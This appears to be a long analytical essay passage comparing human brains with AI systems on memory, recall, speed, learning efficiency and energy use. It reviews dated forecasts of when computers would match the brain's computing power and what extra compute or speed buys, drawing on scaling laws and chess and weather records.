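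A language model's own memory is a fairer comparison, because the model uses it to produce answers. The model stores what it learns in its parameters, the numbers set by training. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much each parameter can hold by training hundreds of models on random strings. Random strings contain no pattern, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them, and the improvement in its predictions gives the number of bits stored. As the researchers added more strings, the total stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 bits to 32 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the extra disk space added no memory.

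Other experiments give lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits per parameter for made-up facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits per parameter when small models had to memorise random labels.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters holds about 29 billion bits. This extrapolates to a model about five times larger than the largest that Morris and colleagues tested, which had 1.5 billion parameters. The total is nearly 30 times Landauer's figure for a person and close to Zheng and Meister's ceiling for a century of memorising. Their synapse count is 17,000 times larger, and a model would need about 140 trillion parameters to match it. Even at 0.8 bits per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter model holds six times Landauer's figure.

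### What language models know

A disk that contains all of Wikipedia can't answer a question, and language models have a milder form of the same problem.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues separated what a model has stored from what it can recall. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, which companies almost certainly use in training. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to where the fact appeared, then had it complete the sentence or answer a question. To test whether it knew the fact, they asked four questions without the passage, two in each direction. A question in one direction might be "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?" and a question in the other might be "Where did Oasis play its first gig?" They counted a fact as known only if the model answered all four questions correctly more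 than half the time.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts. When they had to answer immediately, though, they failed to recall 25 to 33 percent. Letting models reason before they answered recovered 40 to 65 percent of the stored facts that they had failed to recall directly. Larger models stored more facts but weren't necessarily better at recalling them. This is awkward for the doubling-mind argument, which assumes that knowledge grows along with memory. (Four questions per fact is a strict test, and plenty of people would fail it on facts they would say they knew.)

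Models do worse on harder questions. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark run by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, measures factual recall across economically relevant fields. The best score was 56 percent correct in March 2026 and 57 percent in April. In a later table, which includes models released in September, Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 68 percent. The company also publishes an index that rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones but not refusals, and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 46 on it. If the index is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its description suggests, the model got about 22 percent of the questions wrong and declined to answer the other 10 percent.

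The human score is hard to estimate because no one person could study all the fields the questions cover. Current models surely have a broader range of written knowledge than any individual. An expert may still be more reliable in her own field, and everybody knows a great deal that nobody has written down, such as which colleague to ask about a broken machine.

These scores also don't give a doubling time for knowledge, because a score of 68 percent can't double and the same model would score lower on a harder test.

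### Clock rates and thinking speed

Speed comparisons usually set neurons, which fire at most about 200 times a second, against processors, which run at about 2 billion cycles a second. That makes the processor ten million times faster. Light travels at 300 million metres a second, 2.5 million times as fast as the fastest nerve signals, which travel at 120 metres a second.

*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book about superintelligence, uses switching speeds to illustrate how fast a machine could think. Transistors can switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times. If a machine needed a thousand switching steps in series to do the work of a single nerve impulse, it could still think 10,000 times faster than a person. The authors present this as an illustration of what physics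 allows and do not claim to know how many transistors it takes to simulate a neuron. Their example leaves out the calculation that determines whether a neuron fires, although they would be surprised if it needed many more than a thousand steps in series.

This seems reasonable as a claim about what is physically possible, but it requires a machine with separate circuits for each of the brain's 86 billion neurons, so that all of them can work at once. Ordinary processors reuse the same circuits for one calculation after another and spend much of their time moving numbers to and from memory. If a processor completed ten million steps in the time a neuron takes to fire once, but had to update ten million neurons in turn, at one step each, it would only just keep up with real time, so its faster clock would give it no advantage. A machine of any speed would also need the right program.

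### The speed of human behaviour

The human brain is slow as a whole, even though it has fast parts. Zheng and Meister estimate that people act, perceive and think at about 10 bits a second. Their simplest example is an advanced typist who types 120 words a minute, which is ten characters a second at five characters a word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second.

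Tasks that depend less on the fingers give similar results. A champion who solves a Rubik's cube blindfolded first studies it for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so he takes in 65 bits, or 11.8 bits a second. A memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled deck in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits a second. Some activities have higher rates, including reading at 28 to 45 bits a second and speech at 39. The figure of 10 bits a second is therefore a rough one for a range from about 5 to 50.

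The estimate counts only differences that change the outcome of a task. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, hitting a different key counts, but hitting the same key slightly harder does not. The figure therefore leaves out most of the fine control of muscles, and it does not measure how much calculation the brain does to produce those few bits. The eyes alone deliver about a billion bits a second, 100 million times the rate of behaviour. A single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits a second, the same rate as a whole person's behaviour.

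Machine rates should be counted the same way as human rates. In a *New York Times* article on the estimate, Zimmer (2024) mentions that high-definition video takes about 5 million bits a second. But most of those bits describe pixels, which we would not count when measuring the rate of a person who watches the film and retells the plot.

Text allows a fairer comparison. Commercial language models typically write between a few dozen and a few hundred tokens a second. A token is a word or part of a word, and averages about three-quarters of an English word. A model that writes 50 tokens a second produces about 2,250 words a minute, which is 19 times the typist's speed and 14 times the 160 words a minute recommended for spoken presentations. It also writes four to seven times as fast as people read, since Zheng and Meister's rates for reading correspond to roughly 340 to 540 words a minute.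 Counted at one bit per character, as for the typist, the model's output is about 190 bits a second.

The model's lead in writing speed is thus about 19-fold, much smaller than the ten-million-fold lead in clock rate. At one doubling every eighteen months, a 19-fold lead takes about 6 years to build up and a ten-million-fold lead takes 35. The writing comparison covers only the speed of output. The typist was copying, and people who have to work out what to write are much slower. But many models now write out long reasoning before they answer, so their answers can take minutes despite the fast output.

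Zheng and Meister nevertheless endorse a version of the doubling argument. They consider it clear that machines will excel at every task people now perform, "simply because their computing power doubles every two years". They don't explain why more computing power would produce that performance, which is odd in a paper about how little behaviour so much neural hardware produces.

### Differences that a single capacity hides

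The clearest advantage machines have over people is that they can be copied. Morris and colleagues put the size of a model with 8 billion parameters at about 32 gigabytes. A typical American home connection, which Zimmer puts at 262 million bits a second, can download it in about 16 minutes, and the copy works as well as the original. Passing on Landauer's billion bits at 10 bits a second would take a person three years without sleep, or 16 years if the listener retained only two bits a second. Each person also has to start again from infancy, whereas a company trains a model once and can shorten the training by using more processors. A child's development can't be hurried in the same way.

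Copying an AI model is easier than combining what its copies have separately learned. Engineers generally can't combine that knowledge by adding the copies' parameters together, but they can train the next version on records of what each copy did.

A company can also run many copies of a model at once, and twice as many processors can run about twice as many copies. A person thinks about one thing at a time. People follow one conversation at a party, and even chess grandmasters consider moves one after another. But a thousand copies should be compared with a thousand people, who can also divide up their work. Identical copies are likely to repeat each other's mistakes because they lack the different backgrounds that people bring to the work.

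A machine can be large enough to fill a building, since it doesn't have to fit inside a skull. A nerve signal travelling at 120 metres a second takes a little over a millisecond to cross 15 centimetres of brain, and light travels about 375 kilometres in that time. Signals moving at close to the speed of light could therefore cross a machine the size of a city in less time than a nerve signal takes to cross a brain.

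The brain's advantages are mostly in learning. The 8-billion-parameter model that Morris and colleagues describe trained on 15 trillion tokens. A child who heard speech at 160 words a minute for sixteen hours a day would have heard about a billion words by the age of 18, and no real child hears that many. The model still needed about ten thousand times as much text. Children also see and touch things, which gives them information that isn't in the words. More hardware lets a model process more text, but it does not reduce the amount the model needs. By Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency at learning, this comparison matters most, and children are far more efficient than the model at learning language.

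People also keep learning as they work. Bartol and colleagues calculated that a synapse would have to average its signals over a few seconds to about 20 minutes to reach the precision they observed, so experience can adjust a brain within a working day. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after its release. The model can use what a user tells it during a conversation and keep notes, but it doesn't acquire a skill through practice, as an apprentice does, until somebody trains it again. Faster processors make retraining cheaper but don't solve the problem of learning steadily from a few examples.

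The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a fast typist's brain, at two words a second, uses about 10 joules per word. A single data-centre processor can draw several hundred watts, but it may well use less energy per word when it serves many users at once. Training a large model takes far more energy than a brain uses in growing up. Over 18 years, a brain uses about 3,200 kilowatt-hours. A thousand processors at 500 watts each would use that much in about six hours, and developers train large models on thousands of processors for weeks. Adding hardware increases the energy used, and only more efficient chips or methods reduce it.

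### Which thresholds machines have passed

By the 1970s, machines could store more raw data than people retain, according to Landauer's estimate from memory tests. Language models with a few billion parameters also exceed that estimate, and they can use what they store, although no model with 8 billion parameters comes near the number of bits that human synapses could hold. Passing the estimate in raw storage changed little because storage alone doesn't produce intelligence, as shown by a compact disc, which also holds more than the estimate.

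AI models can recall a wider range of written facts than any individual person. They are not consistently more reliable than experts, and the tests barely measure knowledge that nobody has written down.

The speed gap between people and machines depends on the task. Calculators passed people at arithmetic decades ago, and language models now write about twenty times faster than a fast typist. Nobody has measured a general ratio of thinking speeds. People still need far less experience than machines to learn a language.

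The three crossings therefore have different dates, and each date moves by years or decades with the choice of measure.

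## Predictions dated by when computers would match the brain

Since the 1980s, several writers have turned the doubling argument into dated forecasts, and enough of the dates have passed to check them. Most of these writers estimated how many operations per second the brain performs, extended a trend in computer speed, and found the year in which computers would match the brain. This is the crossing formula with the human level, H, in operations per second. Treating that year as the date of human-level AI also requires assuming that the right software will be ready when the hardware is.

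### How many operations a second

The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina, because he knew how to program a computer to do a similar job. About ten times a second, the retina sends about a million signals down the optic nerve, each indicating an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each such detection, so in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) he put the retina at 100 × 1 million × 10, or a billion, instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 instructions a second for the whole brain.

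Moravec checked this figure against Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. Its specialized chips did the equivalent of about 3 × 10^12 instructions a second, a thirtieth of his estimate for a brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Moravec had no independent reason to pick a thirtieth, which makes the check less convincing.

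Bostrom calculated an upper bound by multiplying 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second per synapse and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10^17, which he rounded to 10^17. A machine would need this much computing power if it had to simulate every neuron individually. Moravec's lower figure assumes that programmers can replace clusters of about a thousand neurons with efficient code, which would require knowing what the clusters do.

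Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, compared four methods of estimation and drew on conversations with more than 30 experts. In a summary for Open Philanthropy, his employer, he judged it more likely than not that 10^15 floating-point operations a second (FLOP/s) would be enough. His range was 10^13 to 10^17. The blogger Scott Alexander (2022), in *Biological Anchors*, gets 10^15 by multiplying 10^15 synapses by about one signal a second at each and one operation per signal. Bostrom's total is higher mainly because he assumed a hundred signals a second.

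If computing power doubles every eighteen months, computers would reach the bottom of Carlsmith's range 20 years before the top. More detailed simulations would need even more computing power. In 2005 Bostrom added a figure of 2 × 10^19 for simulating a whole brain at the level of detail planned by the Blue Brain project, which aimed to copy the workings of individual neurons.

### Filling Lake Michigan

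The journalist Kevin Drum illustrated the method in *Mother Jones* in 2013 with a thought experiment, which *Between here and paradise* (2017) quotes at length. Lake Michigan is empty in 1940, and someone pours in one fluid ounce of water, then two ounces eighteen months later, then four eighteen months after that, and so on. The lake holds about a gallon by 1950 and a swimming pool's worth by 1970. In 2010 it has a few inches of water here and there, but by 2020 it is about 40 feet deep, and by 2025 it is full. Drum started in 1940 because the first programmable computer appeared around then. ConservativeHome explains that he chose Lake Michigan because its volume in fluid ounces roughly equals the number of calculations the brain does per second.

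The arithmetic for the water is right. Lake Michigan holds about 4,900 cubic kilometres, or 1.7 × 10^17 US fluid ounces. After n doublings, the lake contains 2^(n+1) − 1 ounces, because each addition is one ounce more than all the previous additions combined. The 56th doubling, at the start of 2024, leaves the lake nearly 90 percent full, and the 57th, in the middle of 2025, overfills it.

The lake matches the brain less closely. Drum put the brain at 10 petaflops, or 10^16 operations a second, according to Wood (2013) in *Your Brain = Lake Michigan*. The lake holds about 17 times that many fluid ounces. A computer that did one operation a second in 1940 and stayed on schedule would have reached 10^16 after 53 doublings, around the end of 2019, when the lake would still have been mostly empty.

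Drum's own history of computing fits the lake example even less well. In a passage that The Daily Beast's *The Robots Are Coming!* (2013) reprinted, computers rise from a trillionth of the brain's power to a thousandth. That is a billionfold increase, or 30 doublings, while the lake example has nearly 49 doublings between 1940 and 2013. Thirty doublings in 73 years is one about every 2.4 years, and at that pace computers would match the brain in about 2037.

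Drum allowed that "raw speed isn't everything", and in Mother Jones' *Who Will Own Our Future Robot Overlords?* (2013) he called the article a provocation more than a proof. People who retold it were less careful. *Between here and paradise* equates the ounces of water in the lake with the brain's neurons, but the brain has about a million times fewer neurons than the lake has ounces. Kotak, writing after 2025, claimed that the lake had filled and that machine intelligence would exceed humanity's by an order of magnitude within six years. Six years is four doublings, or a factor of 16, so the arithmetic is right, but Kotak applies the doublings to intelligence, whereas the water originally represented computing power.

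### What happened on the dates

In an earlier forecast, from 1988, Moravec estimated the brain's capacity at 10^13 calculations a second and expected human-level AI by 2010. Kurzweil, in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), multiplied the brain's 100 trillion connections by 200 calculations a second each to get 2 × 10^16, and expected a $1,000 computer to match that by about 2020. By 2001 he had moved the date to 2023.

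| Forecaster | Brain, operations a second | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | Supercomputers match the brain and human-level AI arrives by 2010 | Hardware two years early; no such AI in 2010 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | $1,000 machines match the brain in the 2020s | Roughly right, if low-precision arithmetic counts |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10^14 to 10^17 | Top supercomputers reach the lower figure in 2004–2008 and the upper in 2015–2024; a case for superintelligence by 2033 | Hardware right on both; superintelligence still open |
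| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 | A $1,000 computer matches the brain by about 2020; human-level AI by 2029 | Hardware short by a factor of roughly 100; AI still open |
| Drum, 2013 | 10^16 | An average computer matches the brain by 2025 | Short by a factor of hundreds at least |

The forecasts for supercomputers were fairly accurate. IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations a second by October 2005, and by 2022 a Japanese machine could do 10^17.

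Predictions of when cheap computers would match the brain did worse. Moravec thought price mattered most, because nobody would tie up a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one person when "inexpensive original-model humans" were available by the million. By his estimate that the brain performs 10^14 operations a second, computers are now cheap enough to compete with people. Alexander puts the price of computation in 2020 at about $1 for 10^17 operations, so an hour at 10^14 a second cost about $3.60, less than most workers in rich countries earn in an hour. The hour cost $36 at Carlsmith's brain estimate of 10^15 and $3,600 at Bostrom's upper bound.

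As for ability, a supercomputer of 2008 had all the operations that Moravec's first forecast called for, and nobody could make it hold a sensible conversation. Language models that could do so came more than a decade later. The forecasts for 2029 and 2033 still have years to run, and AI has improved so much since 2020 that neither looks rash any more. (Bostrom never claimed that his was the likeliest outcome. He had set out "the case for" superintelligence by 2033, and in 2008 he put the probability below 50 percent.)

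Critics have long suspected that such dates reflect the forecaster more than the evidence. According to Platt's law, a half-serious rule, every forecast puts strong AI thirty years ahead. Moravec's first date and Kurzweil's date of 2023 were each 22 years away when they gave them. But the predicted date has lately stopped getting later. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander described current opinion as ranging from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

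### Slower chips and bigger budgets

Moravec wrote in 1998 that computer capacity had doubled every two years after World War II, every eighteen months in the 1980s and every twelve months in the late 1990s, and he thought the doubling time might shrink further. Bostrom doubted that Moore's law had much predictive power beyond about 2012.

Bostrom was right to be cautious. In the mid-2000s, shrinking transistors stopped saving as much power as before, heat ended the steady rise in clock speeds, and engineers had to rely mostly on more processors working in parallel. Alexander reports that by 2022 the price of computation was halving about every 2.5 years on the long-term trend and every three to four years on recent data.

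The computation used to train AI grew much faster than this. Alexander's 2026 review uses figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, in which the compute available for training grows by a factor of 3.6 each year.

| Quantity | Doubling time | Time for a thousandfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| Chip performance, popular figure | 18 months | 15 years |
| Computation per dollar, 2022 | 2.5 to 4 years | 25 to 40 years |
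| Compute available for AI training | 6.5 months | 5.4 years |

Computing prices therefore fell more slowly than the fixed schedule implied, while the compute used to train AI grew much faster. If prices halve every 2.5 years, cheaper hardware multiplies training compute by only about 1.3 a year, and the remaining factor of 2.7 has to come from larger budgets and longer training runs. The money available eventually limits that growth. If spending alone had to supply the factor of 2.7, the cost of a training run would rise from a billion dollars to a trillion in seven years.

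Shrinking budgets have also held back AI researchers' computing power. Bostrom quotes Moravec on the decades when their computers stayed at about a million instructions per second. Computation per dollar kept doubling, but the price of the machines they could afford fell from $10 million in the mid-1960s to $10,000 in the late 1980s, which cancelled the gain. Once budgets stopped falling, their personal computers went from 10 million instructions per second in 1993 to over 100 million in 1997.

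### Whether the brain's compute can date anything

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, thinks the method fails even when the hardware forecast comes true. In a 2021 essay that Alexander reviews, he observes that the brain runs on about 20 watts and asks whether human-level AI should arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. People can see that this is silly because they know that brains and chips use energy differently. Brains and chips also use computation differently, and comparing their operations only sounds more sensible because people know less about how either turns operations into thought.

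Alexander adds a Victorian who wants to date the first spaceship. The moon travels through space, so a ship as big as the moon ought to manage it. The largest ships had reached 200 metres by 1858 and were doubling in length about every 18 years. The moon, on the Victorian's rather poor estimate, is 350,000 metres across, or 10.8 doublings away, and the first spaceship will fly in 2052. (Alexander cheerfully admits to fudging the numbers to land there.)

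He chose 2052 because Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, had arrived at that year in 2020. Her report, known as Bio Anchors, gave a 50 percent chance by 2052 of AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra had tried to repair the flaw in Moravec's method. An estimate in operations per second says what it takes to run a finished mind, but somebody has to train the mind first, which takes far more. She put the finished AI at 10^16 FLOP/s and its training at between 10^30 and 10^36 operations in total, depending on how long the AI must wait to find out whether what it did was any good. The Japanese supercomputer could run ten such minds at once, yet it would need 300,000 years for even the smallest of these training runs. (Moravec had thought of training as well. He imagined factory computers a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, which on Cotra's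 numbers is much too small.)

Cotra also tried other anchors. One was the computation in a human childhood, which is 10^24 operations, at 10^15 a second for about a billion seconds. Another was the computation done by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history, which is 10^41 operations if every animal is counted as a nematode worm. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply to the 2026 review, argues that the use of nematodes shows the whole exercise had lost touch with reality, because what nematodes compute has no bearing on how people came to think.

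Cotra's date was off mainly because she underestimated the growth rate, which also matters most in the crossing formula, and not because of the worms. According to Alexander, the result barely changes if she keeps only her most plausible anchor. In 2025 John Crox compared her assumptions with Epoch's figures for effective compute, which is the amount of computation adjusted for how efficiently algorithms use it. Cotra had expected it to grow 3.6 times a year, but it grew 10.7 times, mainly because the efficiency of algorithms rose by 200 percent a year instead of 30. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10^23 operations to train. Going from there to 10^33, a middling estimate of Cotra's, takes 18 years at the slower rate and just under 10 at the faster.

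The usual reply to Yudkowsky is that AI's abilities have followed compute. Moravec noted in 1998 that vision programs could track a white line with a million instructions per second, follow a patch of grey with ten million, and follow a road with a hundred million. In a comment quoted by Alexander, the researcher Carl Shulman argues that compute has grown by many orders of magnitude while the number of people working on AI has grown by only a few, and that researchers tend to find new methods once they have enough compute to experiment. If so, software is less of an independent obstacle than it looks. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses a related 2025 paper, which found that a handful of methods account for most of the apparent progress in language-model training algorithms, and that how much they help depends on how much compute a developer has.

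Chess gives some support to both sides. Paul Christiano, another researcher in the debate, calculated that modern software would have let a team win the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computation, while modern hardware would have cut the cost more than a thousandfold. That makes hardware look far more important. But no practical amount of hardware would let the old programs play at the level of 2015, and by that standard software looks more important.

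Alexander says that no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky expected has appeared since 2020, and that progress has come fairly predictably from compute. The rejoinder disagrees, citing models that spend extra computation on reasoning before they answer. It also estimates that GPT-5 used at most about ten times GPT-4's training compute, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times its predecessor's. Progress sped up anyway, so training compute had become a worse guide to it. There is less dispute about the dates, since Yudkowsky expected AI sooner than Cotra did and opinion has moved toward his view.

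AI has improved with more compute, but this does not show that it will reach human level when it uses as much compute as the brain. A language model with 8 billion parameters does about two operations per parameter for each token, so at 50 tokens a second it uses roughly 8 × 10^11 operations a second. That is less than a hundredth of Moravec's estimate for the brain, yet the model writes fluent prose. The supercomputers of 2008 ran at more than ten times Moravec's estimate and could not write fluent prose.

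Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who has praised Cotra's model, kept its framework but replaced the biological anchors with his own estimate of the compute that human-level AI requires, according to the rejoinder. This is the obvious solution, but the estimate is hard to make because it now has to be based on what AI systems do with the compute they get.

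## What a doubling of computation or speed buys

The doubling-mind argument rests on the assumption that a machine with twice the capacity performs about twice as well. Engineers in several fields have decades of records that can be used to test this assumption, because they have repeatedly given their programs more computing power and scored the results.

### Chess, Go and the weather

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) gathered such records for two games and three industries in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*. Their chess data run from 1957 to 2019, during which the programs' computing power grew about a hundred-million-fold.

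| Field | Measure | Gain from ten times the computing power | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo points | 242 | 73 |
| Go | Elo points | 246 | 74 |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | Average error, °F | 0.33 lower | 0.10 lower |
| Protein folding | Match to the real structure, 0 to 100 | 6.7 | 2.0 |
| Oil exploration at BP | Successful wells, percentage points | 43 | 13 |

In each row, multiplying the computing power by a fixed factor adds a fixed amount to the result. Thompson and his co-authors conclude that these fields need exponential growth in computing power to improve linearly.

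If each player in a chess game always has ten moves to choose from, a program must check 10,000 positions to look four moves ahead and a million to look six ahead. Doubling its computing power therefore lets it look less than a third of a move further ahead. Similarly, doubling a weather model's resolution in all three dimensions takes eight times the computation.

The US weather agency, NOAA, is a real case close to the thought experiment. Its computing power grew by an average of 48 percent a year, doubling every 21 months. Between 1972 and 2017 the average error of its three-day forecasts fell from 5.8 degrees to 3.0, so about 25 doublings cut the error roughly in half.

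These figures are less reliable than they look in the table. The protein-folding figure is based on five programs, and the oil figure on one company, because the researchers dropped three other companies whose data were thin or implausible. In chess, programmers improved the software over the same decades that computers got faster, so a regression can't easily separate the two effects. When IBM's engineers planned Deep Blue, they expected to gain 200 Elo points from each tenfold increase in speed, or about 60 per doubling, which may be closer to the effect of hardware alone.

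Whether the gains look linear also depends on the scale, since Elo is logarithmic. The 73 points gained from each doubling of computation multiply a program's odds of winning by about 1.5. Measured by those odds, chess strength grows as the 0.6 power of computation, and if computation doubles every 18 months, the odds double about every 30 months. So the assumption of proportional performance fails in chess, but on this scale it fails by much less than the phrase "exponential effort for linear gains" suggests.

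### Neural scaling laws

Language models have a regularity of their own. In training, a model learns to predict the next token of a text, and its loss measures how bad its predictions are. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI reported that the loss fell along a smooth curve as they added compute. A general form of the curve is

L(C) = E + k × C^(−a)

where C is the training compute, and k and a are constants that researchers fit to the data. E is the error that no model could remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest is the reducible error, and each doubling of compute multiplies it by 2^(−a), wherever on the curve the developer starts.

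The 2020 curve had no floor (E was zero), and Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* gives its exponent as 0.050. One doubling of compute therefore multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.05), or 0.966, a cut of 3.4 percent. Halving the loss takes 20 doublings, or about a million times the compute, which would take 30 years at eighteen months per doubling.

The result is sensitive to the exponent. Subtracting the irreducible error leaves a smaller remainder, which falls by a larger percentage with each doubling. With an exponent of 0.15, each doubling would remove 10 percent of the reducible error, and halving that error would take fewer than seven doublings.

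In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained on. Model size and training text should grow in equal proportion, so a developer with four times the compute should double both. By this rule, a millionfold increase in compute requires a thousand times as much text. The model in the earlier comparison with children trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the increase would require 15 quadrillion, and developers would presumably have to generate most of them.

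Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, asks why progress has stayed economically worthwhile despite such returns. Lu reads the compute in the law as "logical compute", the work a model has to do regardless of how a machine carries it out. On this reading, the law fixes how much work an improvement takes, but the price of that work can still fall.

Lower loss is also useful only if it improves what a model can do. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) measured ability more directly, by how large a reasoning problem a model could solve. Success fell exponentially as the problems got bigger, but the size at which it fell off grew as a power of the number of parameters. Doubling the parameters therefore multiplies the size of problem a model can handle by a fixed factor, not necessarily two, for as long as the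 power law holds.

### Whether intelligence is the logarithm of compute

A 2026 argument about diminishing returns concludes that intelligence is roughly the logarithm of training compute, and of training data too. As developers add training compute, a system's chance of passing a given task rises along an S-shaped curve. The curve is symmetrical when plotted against the logarithm of compute, adjusted for better algorithms, and lopsided when plotted against compute itself. Some psychologists use the same symmetrical curve for IQ questions, plotting the chance of a correct answer against a person's ability. The argument matches ability on this curve to the logarithm of compute on the other.

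It puts the gain at about 50 IQ points for every tenfold increase in compute, or 15 points per doubling. A mind whose compute doubles every eighteen months would therefore gain 10 points a year. Going from 100 to 1,000 would take 18 tenfold increases, or about 90 years, and would run into physical limits on computing hardware along the way. On this view, a fixed schedule produces steady progress and no explosion.

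The evidence for it is rather weak. People who design AI tests choose tasks that most current systems fail, and they lose interest once every system passes. Almost any kind of improvement would produce an S-shaped curve between those two stages. The exchange rate could also be anywhere in the range estimated in the argument, from 25 points, which would turn the 90 years into 180, to 100 points, which would turn them into 45. An IQ of 1,000 also has even less meaning than an IQ of 200.

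Even if the argument is right and returns are logarithmic, a doubling would still matter. If success on a task rises from 10 percent to 90 percent over a tenfold increase in compute, each doubling multiplies the odds of success by about 3.75. A doubling would then raise a 50 percent success rate to 79 percent, and a 95 percent success rate to 98.6 percent.

That last gain looks trivial. But if a project has 20 such steps and any failure ruins it, the system at 95 percent finishes the project 36 percent of the time, and the system at 98.6 percent finishes it 76 percent of the time. (This treats failures as independent and gives no credit for catching mistakes, so real projects would be less sensitive.)

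Contests have the same property, because the result depends on the difference between the players' levels, not the ratio. In 2021 the best chess program, Stockfish 13, had a rating of 3,547, against 2,882 for Magnus Carlsen at his peak, the highest any human has reached. The program's rating is only 23 percent higher, but the gap of 665 points implies that it would take about 98 percent of the points in a match. At 73 points per doubling, about nine doublings cover that gap, so an opponent whose rating rises only linearly can still become almost unbeatable within fifteen years.

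Diminishing returns need not lead to a ceiling either. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) points out that if each round of improvement adds half as much as the round before, a system never gets past twice its original intelligence. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, answers with the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ..., whose terms also shrink but whose sum has no limit. He is right, though the sum grows about as slowly as a logarithm, taking 12,367 terms to pass 10 and about 270 million to pass 20. Neither series comes from measurements of AI, so the exchange shows only that diminishing returns are compatible with both a ceiling and unlimited growth.

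### More time to think

The compute discussed so far went into building the program or searching a game tree. A developer can also give a finished language model more compute when it answers, by letting it write out longer reasoning or attempt a problem many times. This costs money on every question, whereas a developer pays for training once.

For language models, more speed can improve the quality of answers, up to a point. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model which produces tokens faster can do more reasoning in the same time, and that a small model can sometimes beat a larger one on hard reasoning problems if the extra compute is divided well. The gains depend on the task and on how the system searches for and checks answers.

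*Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) compared 19 models by plotting their accuracy against the logarithm of the compute they used per question. Accuracy rose in roughly straight stretches and then levelled off. It levelled off below 10^16 operations per question on two easier mathematics benchmarks, but kept rising well beyond that on competition mathematics and hard science questions. Extra compute stopped helping when a problem was too complex for the model to reason through.

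*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) attributes the pattern to how good the model was to begin with, with a weak model mostly repeating its failures, a middling one gaining a great deal, and a strong one having little left to gain. For example, if attempts are independent and a checker can recognise a correct answer, a model with a one-in-ten chance per attempt solves the problem 65 percent of the time in ten attempts and 88 percent in twenty. For a model with a one-in-a-million chance per attempt, doubling the number of attempts almost exactly doubles the chance of success, but after twenty attempts that chance is still only about one in 50,000, which is too low to be useful.

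### The fast-thinking dog

Walsh made the same point about speed before reasoning models existed, with his example of the dog that thinks faster but still can't play chess. He adapted the example from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. He accepted that faster computers had helped AI by letting programs learn from more data, and he expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years. But he objected to the idea that clock speed could replace the years of experience and training that human intelligence depends on.

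*AGI Safety Literature Review* collects several replies, including Bostrom's argument that a machine might think a million times faster than a person and so do more than a thousand years of mental work in a day (a million days is about 2,700 years). But this assumes a machine that already thinks as well as a person, so it doesn't apply to Walsh's dog.

Another reply is that engineers might copy a human brain in software. The copy would have human abilities from the start, and faster hardware would let it do more human-level thinking per day. This avoids the objection without refuting it, because the copy's abilities would come from the brain rather than from faster hardware.

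The review also cites Kaj Sotala's work on expertise, on the grounds that a machine with better mental representations could outdo people in the quality of its thinking. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala describes a firefighting lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire with little effect. The room was too hot and too quiet for a kitchen fire, so he ordered everyone out, and moments later the floor collapsed into a burning basement he hadn't known was there. He had recognised that something was wrong before he could say what it was. Novices have to reason their way to an answer, and often do badly because they don't know which facts matter.

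This supports Walsh's argument as much as it answers it. A novice who reasons a thousand times faster still doesn't know what to look at. Novices become experts through practice with feedback. Sotala lists occupations, such as clinical psychology and stockbroking, in which even experienced people perform poorly, and scarce feedback is a likely reason. A fast machine could get through the practice sooner if the feedback came fast enough.

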